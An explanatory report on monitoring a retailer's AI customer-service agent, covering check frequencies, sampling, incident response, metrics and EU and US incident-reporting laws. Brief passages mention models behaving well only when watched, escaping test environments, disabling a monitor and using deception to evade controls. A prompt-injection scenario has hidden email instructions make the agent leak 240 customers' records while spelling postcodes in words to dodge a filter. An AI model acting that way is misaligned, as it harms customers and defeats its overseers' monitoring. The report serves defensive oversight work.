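An alarm helps only if somebody sees it in time, so the retailer has to decide how often to check each part of its system. There is no settled answer for AI. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" and "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011) had already answered the second question for computer systems in general in *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST SP 800-137). They wrote the guide for US federal agencies, but anyone may use it. They call monitoring continuous if an organisation checks its protections and risks often enough to support its decisions about risk. They add that every system collects data at discrete intervals. A yearly check can therefore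 be frequent enough for something that hardly changes, but an hourly check is too infrequent if a theft takes ten minutes.

If the retailer knows how fast a loss can grow, it can calculate how often to check. Refunds are capped at 1,000 euros a day, so a weekly check allows a loss of up to 7,000 euros, which the head of finance accepts. If she would accept only 2,000 euros, she would have to check every two days. An attack that starts at a random moment runs for half an interval on average before the next check. For customers' addresses, the first release already does the harm, so the check has to come before the release.

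### The six steps

Dempsey and colleagues divide the work into six steps, which the retailer could follow like this:

1. Define a strategy. The managers decide how much risk they will tolerate and what they need to know to stay within it. The retailer's three objectives already contain most of this.
2. Establish a programme. The retailer chooses what to measure, how often, and how the figures reach the people who use them.
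3. Implement it. Software collects the data where it can, and employees do the rest by a written routine.
4. Analyse the data and report the findings. Somebody compares the figures with the thresholds and tells the owner of each objective.
5. Respond. The owner reduces the risk, accepts it, passes it to someone else (for example an insurer) or gives up the activity that causes it.
6. Review and update. The retailer drops measures that nobody uses and changes frequencies that no longer fit.

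Dempsey and colleagues consider the plan for acting on the data at least as important as collecting it. They also warn that a measurement is useless if nobody has tested the protection being measured. For example, if the retailer's log shows no refused lookups in a month, either nobody tried to open the wrong record or the database has stopped blocking such attempts.

### What makes a check more or less frequent

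The guide lists ten considerations for setting frequencies. Seven of them concern the system and its threats:

- Volatility, meaning how often a protection is likely to change once it is in place. The retailer's system prompt may change every week, but its rules for vetting new employees hardly ever do.
- The harm that a failure of the system could do.
- Whether other protections depend on the part. If the log server fails, most of the retailer's alarms fail with it.
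- Known weaknesses, which need closer watching until somebody fixes them.
- The organisation's tolerance for risk.
- News of threats. A published attack on agents like the retailer's would justify more frequent checks, at least for a while.
- News of vulnerabilities. If a supplier issues repairs every month, the retailer should look for missing ones at least that often.

The other three are the results of risk assessments, the reviews in step six, and reporting requirements. A quarterly report needs data collected at least every quarter, but Dempsey and colleagues don't want reporting requirements to drive the strategy.

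Different parts of one protection can need checking at different frequencies. In the guide's example, an organisation rarely has to check its list of account types but should often check that it has closed the accounts of people who left. Some checks should follow an event, such as an incident, a new threat or a significant change to the system, instead of a set date.

An AI agent scores high on volatility, since its model can change without notice. The retailer's schedule might be:

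| When | What the retailer checks |
|---|---|
| Before every action | Login and confirmation for a record; both ceilings for a refund; other customers' addresses in a draft reply |
| Every day | Answers to the twenty test messages; running model, prompt and tools against the tested ones; refunds against the payment provider's statement; whether logs are still arriving; a sample of emails |
| Every week | All refunds, with a few invented claims among them |
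| Every month | Who can read message text and use each key; results of planted events; overdue repairs; exceptions that are about to expire |
| After a change of model | The 500 scripted attempts and a month of old emails, before the switch if the model company allows it |
| After a change of prompt | The same 500 attempts, and the old emails that the change should affect |
| After a new tool | What an attacker with full control of the tool could do; whether an objective covers it; then the 500 attempts |
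| After a change of supplier | Who now monitors what; whether the new payment system really refuses a refund above the ceiling; whether the old supplier's keys still work |

If the retailer edits its prompt three times a week, running 500 attempts for each edit will soon become a nuisance, and somebody will skip them when an edit looks harmless. It is easier to collect the edits and release them together on one day, with a way to release urgent changes sooner.

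### How much can a sample find?

Software can check every refund, but some conversations need a person's judgement, and the retailer can't pay anyone to read 2,000 emails a day. If it picks 1 per cent at random, an employee reads 20 a day. Suppose the woman's former partner sends 50 emails to get her new address. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. He would have to send about 300 emails before the chance reached 95 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of his 50 emails, the retailer would have to read about 5.8 per cent of its mail, or 116 emails a day. At two minutes each, that would take nearly four hours.

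The employee also has to recognise the attack when she sees it. If *s* is the share of emails she reads, *r* is the chance that she recognises a hostile one and *n* is the number of hostile emails the attacker sends, her chance of catching him is 1 − (1 − *sr*)ⁿ. With *s* at 1 per cent and *r* at one half, she has only about a 22 per cent chance of catching an attacker who sends 50.

Random samples are better at measuring common problems than at finding rare ones. In a month the employee reads 600 of 60,000 emails. If she finds no attacks, the rule for tests without a success gives an upper bound of 0.5 per cent, so up to 300 of the month's emails could still be attacks.

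Sampling by risk makes sense when the harm involves a few recognisable events. The retailer could have her read every conversation in which the database refused a lookup, perhaps 15 a day. The former partner keeps asking for a record he can't open, so she would probably see his requests on the first day. The retailer could also prioritise conversations from the week after a change of model and those that resemble a newly published attack.

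An attacker who avoids the chosen signs will never appear in such a sample, so the retailer should still spend part of the employee's time on random emails. Dempsey and colleagues likewise allow targeted selection in addition to a random sample but warn that it can introduce bias. If 3 of the 15 refused lookups turn out to be attacks, that doesn't mean a fifth of all email is hostile. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 1* (2024) cautions that sampling at regular intervals can also give unrepresentative results if the data has an underlying pattern. For example, an employee who reads the first 20 emails each morning learns nothing about those that arrive in the afternoon.

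### Can checks relax after a clean record?

Dempsey and colleagues think checks can sometimes be made less often. In their example, an organisation checks its equipment inventory every week for six months and finds few changes, all correctly recorded. It may then check every two weeks or every month. An organisation that reviews its logs every two weeks and finds more and more anomalies may instead want to review them weekly.

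Utah has applied similar reasoning to medicine. The state lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. Doctors review its output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, puts the first stage at 250 renewals per drug class, which could mean many more reviews.

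This is reasonable if mistakes occur at a steady rate. An ordinary patient's blood pressure, for example, doesn't depend on whether a doctor is still checking the AI's work. If doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 independent cases, the upper bound on the rate of serious mistakes would be about 1.2 per cent, falling to about 0.24 per cent if they found none in 1,250.

A fraudster may behave differently when he is under close review. The retailer pays special attention to refunds for accounts less than 30 days old, so he can open twenty accounts, buy something cheap with each, and wait 31 days, so that each has a clean record when he starts claiming fraudulent refunds. More generally, a quiet period under close review shows only how people behave during that review, and an adversary who can wait may act differently once it ends. Some researchers whom Rao and colleagues cite also worry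 that AI systems themselves might behave well only while they can tell that someone is monitoring them.

Relaxing checks also makes the retailer less likely to notice when the quiet period ends. If it cut its random sample from 1 to 0.1 per cent after six good months, its chance of reading at least one of the former partner's 50 emails would drop from 39 to about 5 per cent.

In Utah's pilot, the doctors' review shrinks, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* provides for extensive checks of identity and prescriptions in every phase to prevent misuse. The retailer could likewise check answers about the returns period less often after six months of correct answers. Whatever the record, it should keep the login rule, the ceilings and a minimum random sample, and it shouldn't let outsiders learn when employees review conversations by hand.

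A clean record is also evidence only about the kind of work that produced it. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, warns of "scope creep", where one approval can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended. Utah has since allowed a second company's AI to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. If the retailer lets its agent change delivery addresses, six months of handling refunds well is little evidence that the agent will change addresses safely.

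### Who acts on an alarm?

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance on responding to attacks. The 2012 edition treated response as occasional work for a separate team, usually finished within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues observe that incidents are now frequent and that recovery often takes weeks or months. They focus on making incident response part of how an organisation manages all its cybersecurity risks, and they leave out detailed technical instructions because these change too often and differ too much between organisations.

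Suppose that on a Saturday evening the retailer's software holds back a draft reply because it contains another customer's address. The employee on duty first triages the alarm by confirming that it is real and then estimating how serious and urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival and suggest ranking them by factors such as the importance of the asset, the effect on data, how far the attack has got and how easily the organisation can recover. The address in the draft therefore takes priority over a backlog of slow replies, even if the backlog came first.

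She also needs permission to act. The guidance recommends that an organisation's policy name the roles that may disconnect or shut down technology, and it allows senior managers to decide on drastic steps. A small retailer could sensibly let anyone on duty hold a message, disable a tool or suspend the whole agent, but let only the owner of the objective switch it back on. Restarting needs the stricter rule because a mistaken restart could expose an address, which is worse than the delayed replies a mistaken stop would cause.

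Stopping can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. If the employee on duty pauses the refund tool for two hours on a weekday, a colleague has to handle about 15 refunds by hand, which takes half an hour and costs about 18 euros. Suppose that 8 per cent of alarms are real and that a real attack would take another 500 euros before the investigation ended. The pause then prevents an average loss of 40 euros, which is more than it costs. The same calculation wouldn't justify suspending the agent for a whole day before Christmas.

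Responders sometimes prefer to let an attack continue so that they can watch it. Nelson and colleagues recommend talking to the legal department first, because the attacker may use the delay to reach other systems. The retailer has little to gain from watching, since its logs already hold the emails and tool calls. It should stop the attack, then search other conversations for the same sender and wording, because the attack may be continuing there.

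Afterwards, the retailer has to return the agent to a known good state, meaning a tested combination of model, system prompt, tool settings, policy documents and keys. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for tampering before using them, and checking the restored system before it goes back into service. If the attack came from instructions planted in a delivery note, engineers also have to find and remove them, because restoring the prompt leaves the note in the database and the agent will read it again the next time that customer writes. If the old model behaved safely but the model company has withdrawn it, the retailer has no good state to restore, and employees should handle refunds until the new version passes its tests.

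Nelson and colleagues want organisations to share lessons as soon as they find them, because recovery could take months. Some of those lessons belong in the objectives. The retailer's objective for records lists "anyone who can send email" as the threat actor. After an attack through a delivery note, the retailer should add anyone who can write in a field that the agent reads, and include similar notes in its scripted attempts.

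### What to measure

NIST's guide sorts security measures into four types, depending on whether they show that a protection is in place, how well it works, how quickly it works, or what it means for the organisation's purpose and budget. A regular report on the retailer's agent should include all four:

- Coverage is the share of the agent's actions for which complete logs exist. It shows how much of the system the other figures describe.
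- Precision, the share of alarms that are real, shows how much of the staff's attention goes to false ones.
- Time to detect runs from the attacker's first act until somebody recognises the attack. Time to contain runs from then until the attack can do no more harm.
- The result of planted tests is the share of invented attacks that employees caught.
- Overdue fixes are known weaknesses that somebody should have repaired by now, with the age of the oldest.
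- Accepted exceptions are departures from the retailer's own rules, each with the name of the person who agreed to it and the date on which it ends.
- Impact covers money lost, customers affected and hours of work.

NIST recommends writing down the formula, data source, target and responsible people for each measure. Without a formula, one employee may measure detection time from the first hostile email and another from the alarm. Measuring from the alarm would make every detection look immediate.

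Even with a clear formula, the average time to detect makes monitoring look better than it is, because it leaves out attacks that nobody finds. A company that notices only the clumsiest attacks can still report fast detection. Planted events avoid this problem because the retailer knows when each one began and can count those that nobody found.

### A monthly report on one page

The retailer's lead engineer might write this report for November on the morning of 1 December 2026. All the figures are invented.

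| Subject | November 2026 | How certain is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Records released without login and confirmation | 0 of 18,000 releases | Software checked every release, but it can't see what employees paste into replies |
| Unjustified refunds | 95 to 185 euros a week; limit 200 | Checkers found 9 of 12 invented claims, so the worst week was probably nearer 250 |
| Customers with open orders answered in time | 94% in the week of Black Friday, at least 96% in the others; target 95% | Full count; does not show whether the answers helped |
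| Coverage | Complete logs for 44,400 of 45,000 tool calls | A fault lost ten hours of logs on 17 November; the payment statement for that day shows nothing unexpected |
| Random sample | Read 600 of 60,000 emails; found no attack | Up to 300 of the month's emails could still be attacks |
| Alarms | 150, of which 12 were real (8%) | A second reader disagreed with 1 of 30 closed alarms, so about 5 of the 138 may have been real |
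| Time to detect | Median 3 hours; longest 4 days | Covers only the 12 attacks that staff found |
| Time to contain | Median 25 minutes; longest 14 hours, over a Saturday night | Same 12 attacks |
| Planted events, September to November | Staff caught 25 of 40 (63%) | 95 per cent interval: 47 to 76% |
| Overdue fixes | 2; the older one, removing passwords from message logs, is 23 days late | Known weaknesses only |
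| Accepted exception | The model company changed the model on 30 November. The agent is issuing refunds before the tests finish on 4 December. The head of finance agreed to this | Up to 1,000 euros a day at risk |
| Decision needed today | Should an employee approve every refund until the tests finish? | About two hours' work a day |

If the lead engineer had instead written only "no incidents", the managing director would not have learned that refunds had probably exceeded their limit in one week, or that staff were missing more than a third of planted attacks. The statement would have been true, because none of the 12 attacks obtained a record or pushed refunds over a limit, but she could have written the same thing if the logs had been empty all month or nobody had read the alarms.

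The short version also leaves out the most urgent matter on the page, the untested model. That model received the fraudster's ten complaints on 1 December. If the managing director had read the full report that morning and chosen manual approval, an employee would have seen most of those complaints before any money was paid out.

The column on certainty is worth including, even if some managers find it tiresome, because it changes what they should do. Without it, the refund figure would look comfortably under the limit and nobody would act. NIST recommends using statistics such as confidence intervals to show uncertainty. It also advises starting with few measures and keeping them the same from one period to the next, since a single month's 8 per cent precision means little without other months to compare it with.

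### Engineers, executives and the board

Different readers need different reports at different intervals. In an illustrative example from Dempsey and colleagues, network administrators watch figures that update every minute, and the head of incident response is told about each alert. The official responsible for a group of systems gets a full report every month, and the chief information officer gets a technical one every quarter. The executive in charge of risk gets a general report every year and details of the most critical systems every quarter.

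NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 2* (2024) describes translating technical figures for each reader as a major challenge. It suggests asking which measures would lead to action and which the reader will understand best. The planted events show how much the answers can vary.

The retailer's engineers need a list of the 15 events that staff missed, because a percentage would be almost useless to them. For each event, they need the point at which it was missed and its trace ID, if the logs have one.

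The managing director has to choose between repairs, so she needs to know that staff catch about five attacks in eight, what better training or a better detector would cost, and who would have either one ready and by when.

The board, or in a small firm the owners, should decide whether the company still accepts the risk. A quarterly report of a few sentences can be enough: "A patient fraudster would probably get some false refunds past us. He could take at most 7,000 euros before our weekly check. We catch more test attacks than we did in the summer, but still miss more than a third." The board should also see any exception that managers have renewed more than once, because a temporary risk has become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

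### Who monitors, and what it costs

Rao and colleagues, in a study from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, offer some qualitative evidence on how widely organisations monitor their AI systems, but they don't count how many do so or how much they spend on it. One workshop participant had the impression that many organisations fail to watch for people who adapt their models to produce child sexual abuse material. People who attend a workshop on monitoring are probably more interested in it than most, so their employers may well do more of it than the average company.

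Participants described the cost of comprehensive monitoring as a barrier, especially for agents that work on long tasks and for systems that need human reviewers. Some said either monitoring has to become cheaper or companies have to accept the expense. A lack of qualified staff is another barrier. One participant said an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence".

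The retailer can estimate its own bill from the workload in the November report. The times per item are assumptions.

| Task | Work | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly checks of all refunds | 1,800 refunds, 1 minute each | 30 |
| Alarms | 150 alarms, 10 minutes each | 25 |
| Random sample | 600 emails, 2 minutes each | 20 |
| Planted events | About 13 events, 30 minutes each | 7 |
| Monthly report | One report | 4 |
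| Total | | 86 |

That is about half of a full-time job, or roughly 3,000 euros a month at 35 euros an hour. This is a considerable expense for a company with thirty employees, and the owners may decide to accept more risk instead. Computation costs much less. If a second model read all 60,000 emails at 3,000 tokens each, it would process 180 million tokens, which would cost 180 euros at an assumed price of 1 euro per million. Staff spend about 23 hours a month on false alarms, so a detector that raised half as many would save about 400 euros. The retailer would still save money if that detector doubled the computing bill.

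## When must a security incident be reported outside the organisation?

The retailer writes its monthly report for its own managers. If an attacker obtains customers' addresses, a regulator and the customers may also be entitled to hear about it, and the retailer normally has three days to tell the regulator. It first has to work out what kind of event it is dealing with, because definitions and recipients differ:

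- A flaw in model behaviour is a way to make a model do something it shouldn't, such as a jailbreak. The finder usually tells the model's developer, and often nobody else.
- A software vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker could exploit. The finder tells the maker, and the flaw may get a number in CVE, an international catalogue of vulnerabilities.
- A personal data breach is a security failure that exposes, alters or destroys information about people. It goes to a data protection authority.
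- An AI incident is harm that an AI system or model causes or helps to cause. Depending on the law, it goes to the EU's AI Office, a national regulator or an American state office.

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, belonged to the first two groups, and would also have belonged to the third if an attacker had used it to read a company's customer files. Ordinary cybersecurity has the same problem. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a single incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of a reportable incident.

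### The duties in December 2026

| Law and status | Who reports | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34: in force | The "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours where feasible; people at high risk without undue delay | Data protection authority; the people at high risk |
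| NIS2 Directive, Article 23: in force through national laws | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Awareness of the incident | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72, final report a month after the notice | National incident response team or authority |
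| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14: since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of hardware and software products | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Awareness | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72; final report 14 days after a fix exists, or a month after the notice of an incident | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
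| AI Act, Article 55: in force | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Under the Code of Practice, awareness of the model's involvement | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 73: in practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | A likely link to the system; the outer limit runs from awareness | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority |
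| California, SB 53: since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for imminent risk, an authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 for imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risk, as in California |
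| Illinois: from 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 for imminent risk | State emergency agency and attorney general; for imminent risk, as in California |
| US federal, CIRCIA: final rule pending | Covered organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors | Qualifying cyber incident; ransom payment | Reasonable belief; payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |

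The amendments postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The reporting duty in Article 73 covers only providers of these systems, so it will not apply until the new dates, which are listed in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The amendments did not postpone Article 55, and ComplexDiscovery notes that the AI Office's full enforcement role still began on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office also becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and that it will receive serious incident reports. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model would therefore deal with the AI Office, while a retailer with a high-risk system built on another company's model would normally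 deal with a national authority.

The GDPR deadline may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it from 72 to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk.

### What counts in the American states

California's threshold is much higher than the words "critical safety incident" suggest. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

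- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

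A developer would probably have no duty to tell California if a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, even though security staff would regard the theft as one of the worst things that could happen to the company. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* reports that New York's definition covers much the same four kinds of incident as California's.

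*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. If such an escape injures nobody and causes no catastrophe, it is reportable only if it meets the test for deception. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let the state order an emergency shutdown. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also conclude that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

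When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer finds strong evidence on 1 March that a model has disabled a monitor, and a company committee confirms it on 20 March. Illinois's rule, once it applies, would require a report by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would give it until 4 April. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* starts the period at a determination "or" a reasonable belief, without stating that the earlier one counts. That is the sensible reading, since including reasonable belief would otherwise have little effect.

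California and New York require all frontier developers to report incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million face civil penalties for failing to do so.

### The federal position

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but companies don't have to report under it until a detailed rule takes effect. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the final rule had been with the White House since 1 October. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) warns that the final version could materially change who has to report and what they have to report, so an AI developer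 can't yet be sure whether it will count as critical infrastructure.

Congress might also replace the state duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would require developers to report critical incidents within 24 hours under a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. That deadline would be shorter than the ordinary one in any of the three states, so a national law would not necessarily weaken reporting.

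President Trump's administration has tried to pre-empt state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every such move since December 2025. Developers still have to plan for the states' deadlines for reporting incidents.

California and New York have prepared for a federal regime by letting the state office accept a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer could then meet the state duty by meeting the federal one. New York, unlike California, would still require a copy of each federal report at the same time.

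### Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice turns that into days. It applies to companies that have signed the Code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report within |
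|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers have longer to report a death than a breach, probably because a breach can spread to new victims while the developer investigates. The deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonably likely link between the model and the harm is enough. The Code allows later reports only "in exceptional circumstances".

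The developer has to record and report nine items, as far as it knows them:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the material that shows the model's involvement
6. what the developer has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. the root cause, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed
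9. related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses

The first report covers items 1 to 7, and the developer states which facts are still missing. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report with all nine items within 60 days of resolving it. The developer keeps the records for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later.

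Suppose a developer learns on 1 October that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network. It has to send the first report by 6 October and, if it sends it that day, an update by 3 November. If it resolves the incident on 10 November, the final report is due by 9 January. "Resolved" means that the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The developer decides when it has done this, and the Code sets no deadline, but the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

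Item 8 is the hardest to supply after an incident. A developer with a zero-retention contract may have no record of the input that caused the harm. The drafters warned that information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, so companies need to track it beforehand.

Developers also depend on outsiders to learn about incidents. The Code requires them to look through police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and the companies that build on their models where to report incidents. California requires much less. Its reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A regulator can process such a form quickly but would learn little from it about the incident's cause.

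### One leak, several clocks

Suppose one of the retailer's engineers lets the agent open records without a customer login, to speed up answers about parcels in the rush before Christmas. On Sunday, 6 December 2026, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. The agent opens 240 customers' records and replies with their names, addresses and order histories. The attacker has told it to write the house numbers and postcodes in words, so the check on outgoing mail misses them.

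At 10:00 on Monday, the head of customer data sees an alarm for 240 releases without a login. By 11:00 she has read the replies and knows that the data was disclosed. European data protection authorities treat a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that the breach has affected personal data, so the retailer's 72-hour notification period starts at 11:00 at the latest. It has until 11:00 on Thursday to notify the authority.

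| Duty | Retailer | Model company |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes: 72 hours to the authority; people at high risk without undue delay | Must tell the retailer without undue delay about a breach of data it handles on the retailer's behalf |
| AI Act, Article 55, and Commitment 9 | No: it did not develop the model | Perhaps: 15 days if the leak infringes fundamental-rights obligations, 5 if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
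| AI Act, Article 73 | No: the agent is not high-risk | No |
| NIS2 | No: it is an ordinary shop with thirty employees | Only if it is a covered cloud provider and the incident is significant for its own service |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No: it sells no software | Probably not, if it offers the model only through an API |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No: nobody has been hurt, and New York's law is not yet in force |
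| CIRCIA | No | No: the final rule is not in force |

The retailer's notice has to describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the response, and give a contact. The retailer can leave out details it doesn't yet have and send them later. It also has to document the breach internally, as it would for a breach too minor to report.

If the 240 customers include the woman who moved to escape her former partner, the retailer should telephone her on Monday. She faces a high risk, and a letter that arrives on Thursday could be too late. For most of the others, the main danger is a convincing fake message about a real order. Even if the law doesn't require the retailer to warn them, they can protect themselves only if they know about the incident.

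It is less clear whether the model company must report the incident. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the retailer has probably infringed its obligation to secure the data. Read literally, the Code would then require a developer whose model indirectly led to the infringement to report it within 15 days. If the retailer tells the model company on Tuesday, the report would be due by 23 December. But the same reading would require a developer to report small leaks from thousands of shops, which is probably not the purpose of a chapter on systemic risk. A cautious developer could ask the AI Office whether it must report, or include several similar leaks in one report, which the Code permits if they occur within the reporting period.

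If the retailer never tells the model company about an incident, the model company's reporting deadline may never start. The retailer has no general duty under the AI Act to tell it, since the agent is not high-risk. The page that divides duties between the two companies should therefore require each to notify the other of incidents within a day.

Other deadlines would apply if the facts were slightly different. If the retailer had bought the agent as packaged software and the attacker had exploited a flaw in it, the software's maker would have 24 hours from learning of the attack to send a warning under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the former partner used the leaked address to find and injure the woman, the Code's deadline would be 15 days for the harm to her health, or 10 days if she died. California's definition also includes "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily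 injury. The law does not define loss of control, so it is unclear whether an agent that follows an attacker's instructions qualifies.

The reporting duties in these laws don't depend on whether the retailer breached its own objective. Releasing a single address without a login breaches the objective for records, but the retailer wouldn't have to notify the authority if, for example, the only recipient was the customer's husband at the same address and there was probably no risk to her. An attack that stays within the accepted limits may still have to be reported. The retailer should check the legal requirements separately for each incident and, if it decides not to report, write down why.

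### Voluntary channels

Most flaws in AI systems harm nobody before someone finds them, so most of the duties above do not apply. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the supplier privately, and the two agree when to publish. Many researchers allow the supplier about 90 days. The process works best when one supplier can repair the flaw for everyone. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak after Aim Security reported it.

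This process works poorly for flaws in model behaviour. A jailbreak may work on models from five companies, so the finder has to get all five to agree on a publication date. If a flaw has no complete fix, as with prompt injection, waiting for one could mean never publishing. The finder can then describe the type of attack and the limits that contain it, but withhold the exact wording.

Several channels take reports about attacks as well as flaws:

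- MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, opened its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. Companies submit incidents, and MITRE shares anonymised data with a trusted group of contributors.
- CISA's *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025 explains what AI developers and operators can usefully send to the agency and how it may pass the information on.
- CISA's general form is open to any organisation. The agency expanded it on 9 November 2026, and it now asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. It describes attackers' actions in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of their methods. A federal programme can protect the submissions from public disclosure, as Mascellino notes.
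- Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* has a portal where members of the public, as well as developers, can confidentially report critical safety incidents. The state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.
- The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect public cases, largely from news coverage.

Companies also exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, each of which usually serves one industry. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, had already agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The retailer can't join a forum for model developers, but the Retail & Hospitality ISAC serves companies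 like it.

American companies share cybersecurity information more readily when the law protects them from lawsuits for doing so. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave them this protection. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November to renew the Act for ten years. If companies can't be sure from year to year that the protection will continue, their lawyers may reasonably advise them to share less.

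### How much goes unreported

Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. The count covers only incidents that journalists and volunteers noticed, so it is likely to include a deepfake of a politician but not a case where a shop quietly refunds the victims of a manipulated agent. The figure could rise because there are more incidents, more reporters interested in AI or more volunteers.

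In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see whom the gang had attacked. Only about 20 per cent of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement, even though ransomware is hard to miss because it locks the victim's files. The share of prompt injections that organisations report is probably even smaller, because many organisations never detect them.

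Researchers can estimate the total number of incidents from two incomplete lists. If one list has *A* incidents, the other has *B*, and *C* appear on both, the estimated total is *AB* / *C*. For example, lists of 100 and 80 incidents with 20 in common suggest about 400 incidents, of which 240 are on neither list. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two databases compiled from the same newspapers violate that assumption, so they overlap too much and the estimate is too low. A regulator's confidential list and a public list compiled from press reports would be a better pair.

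### Should reporting be mandatory?

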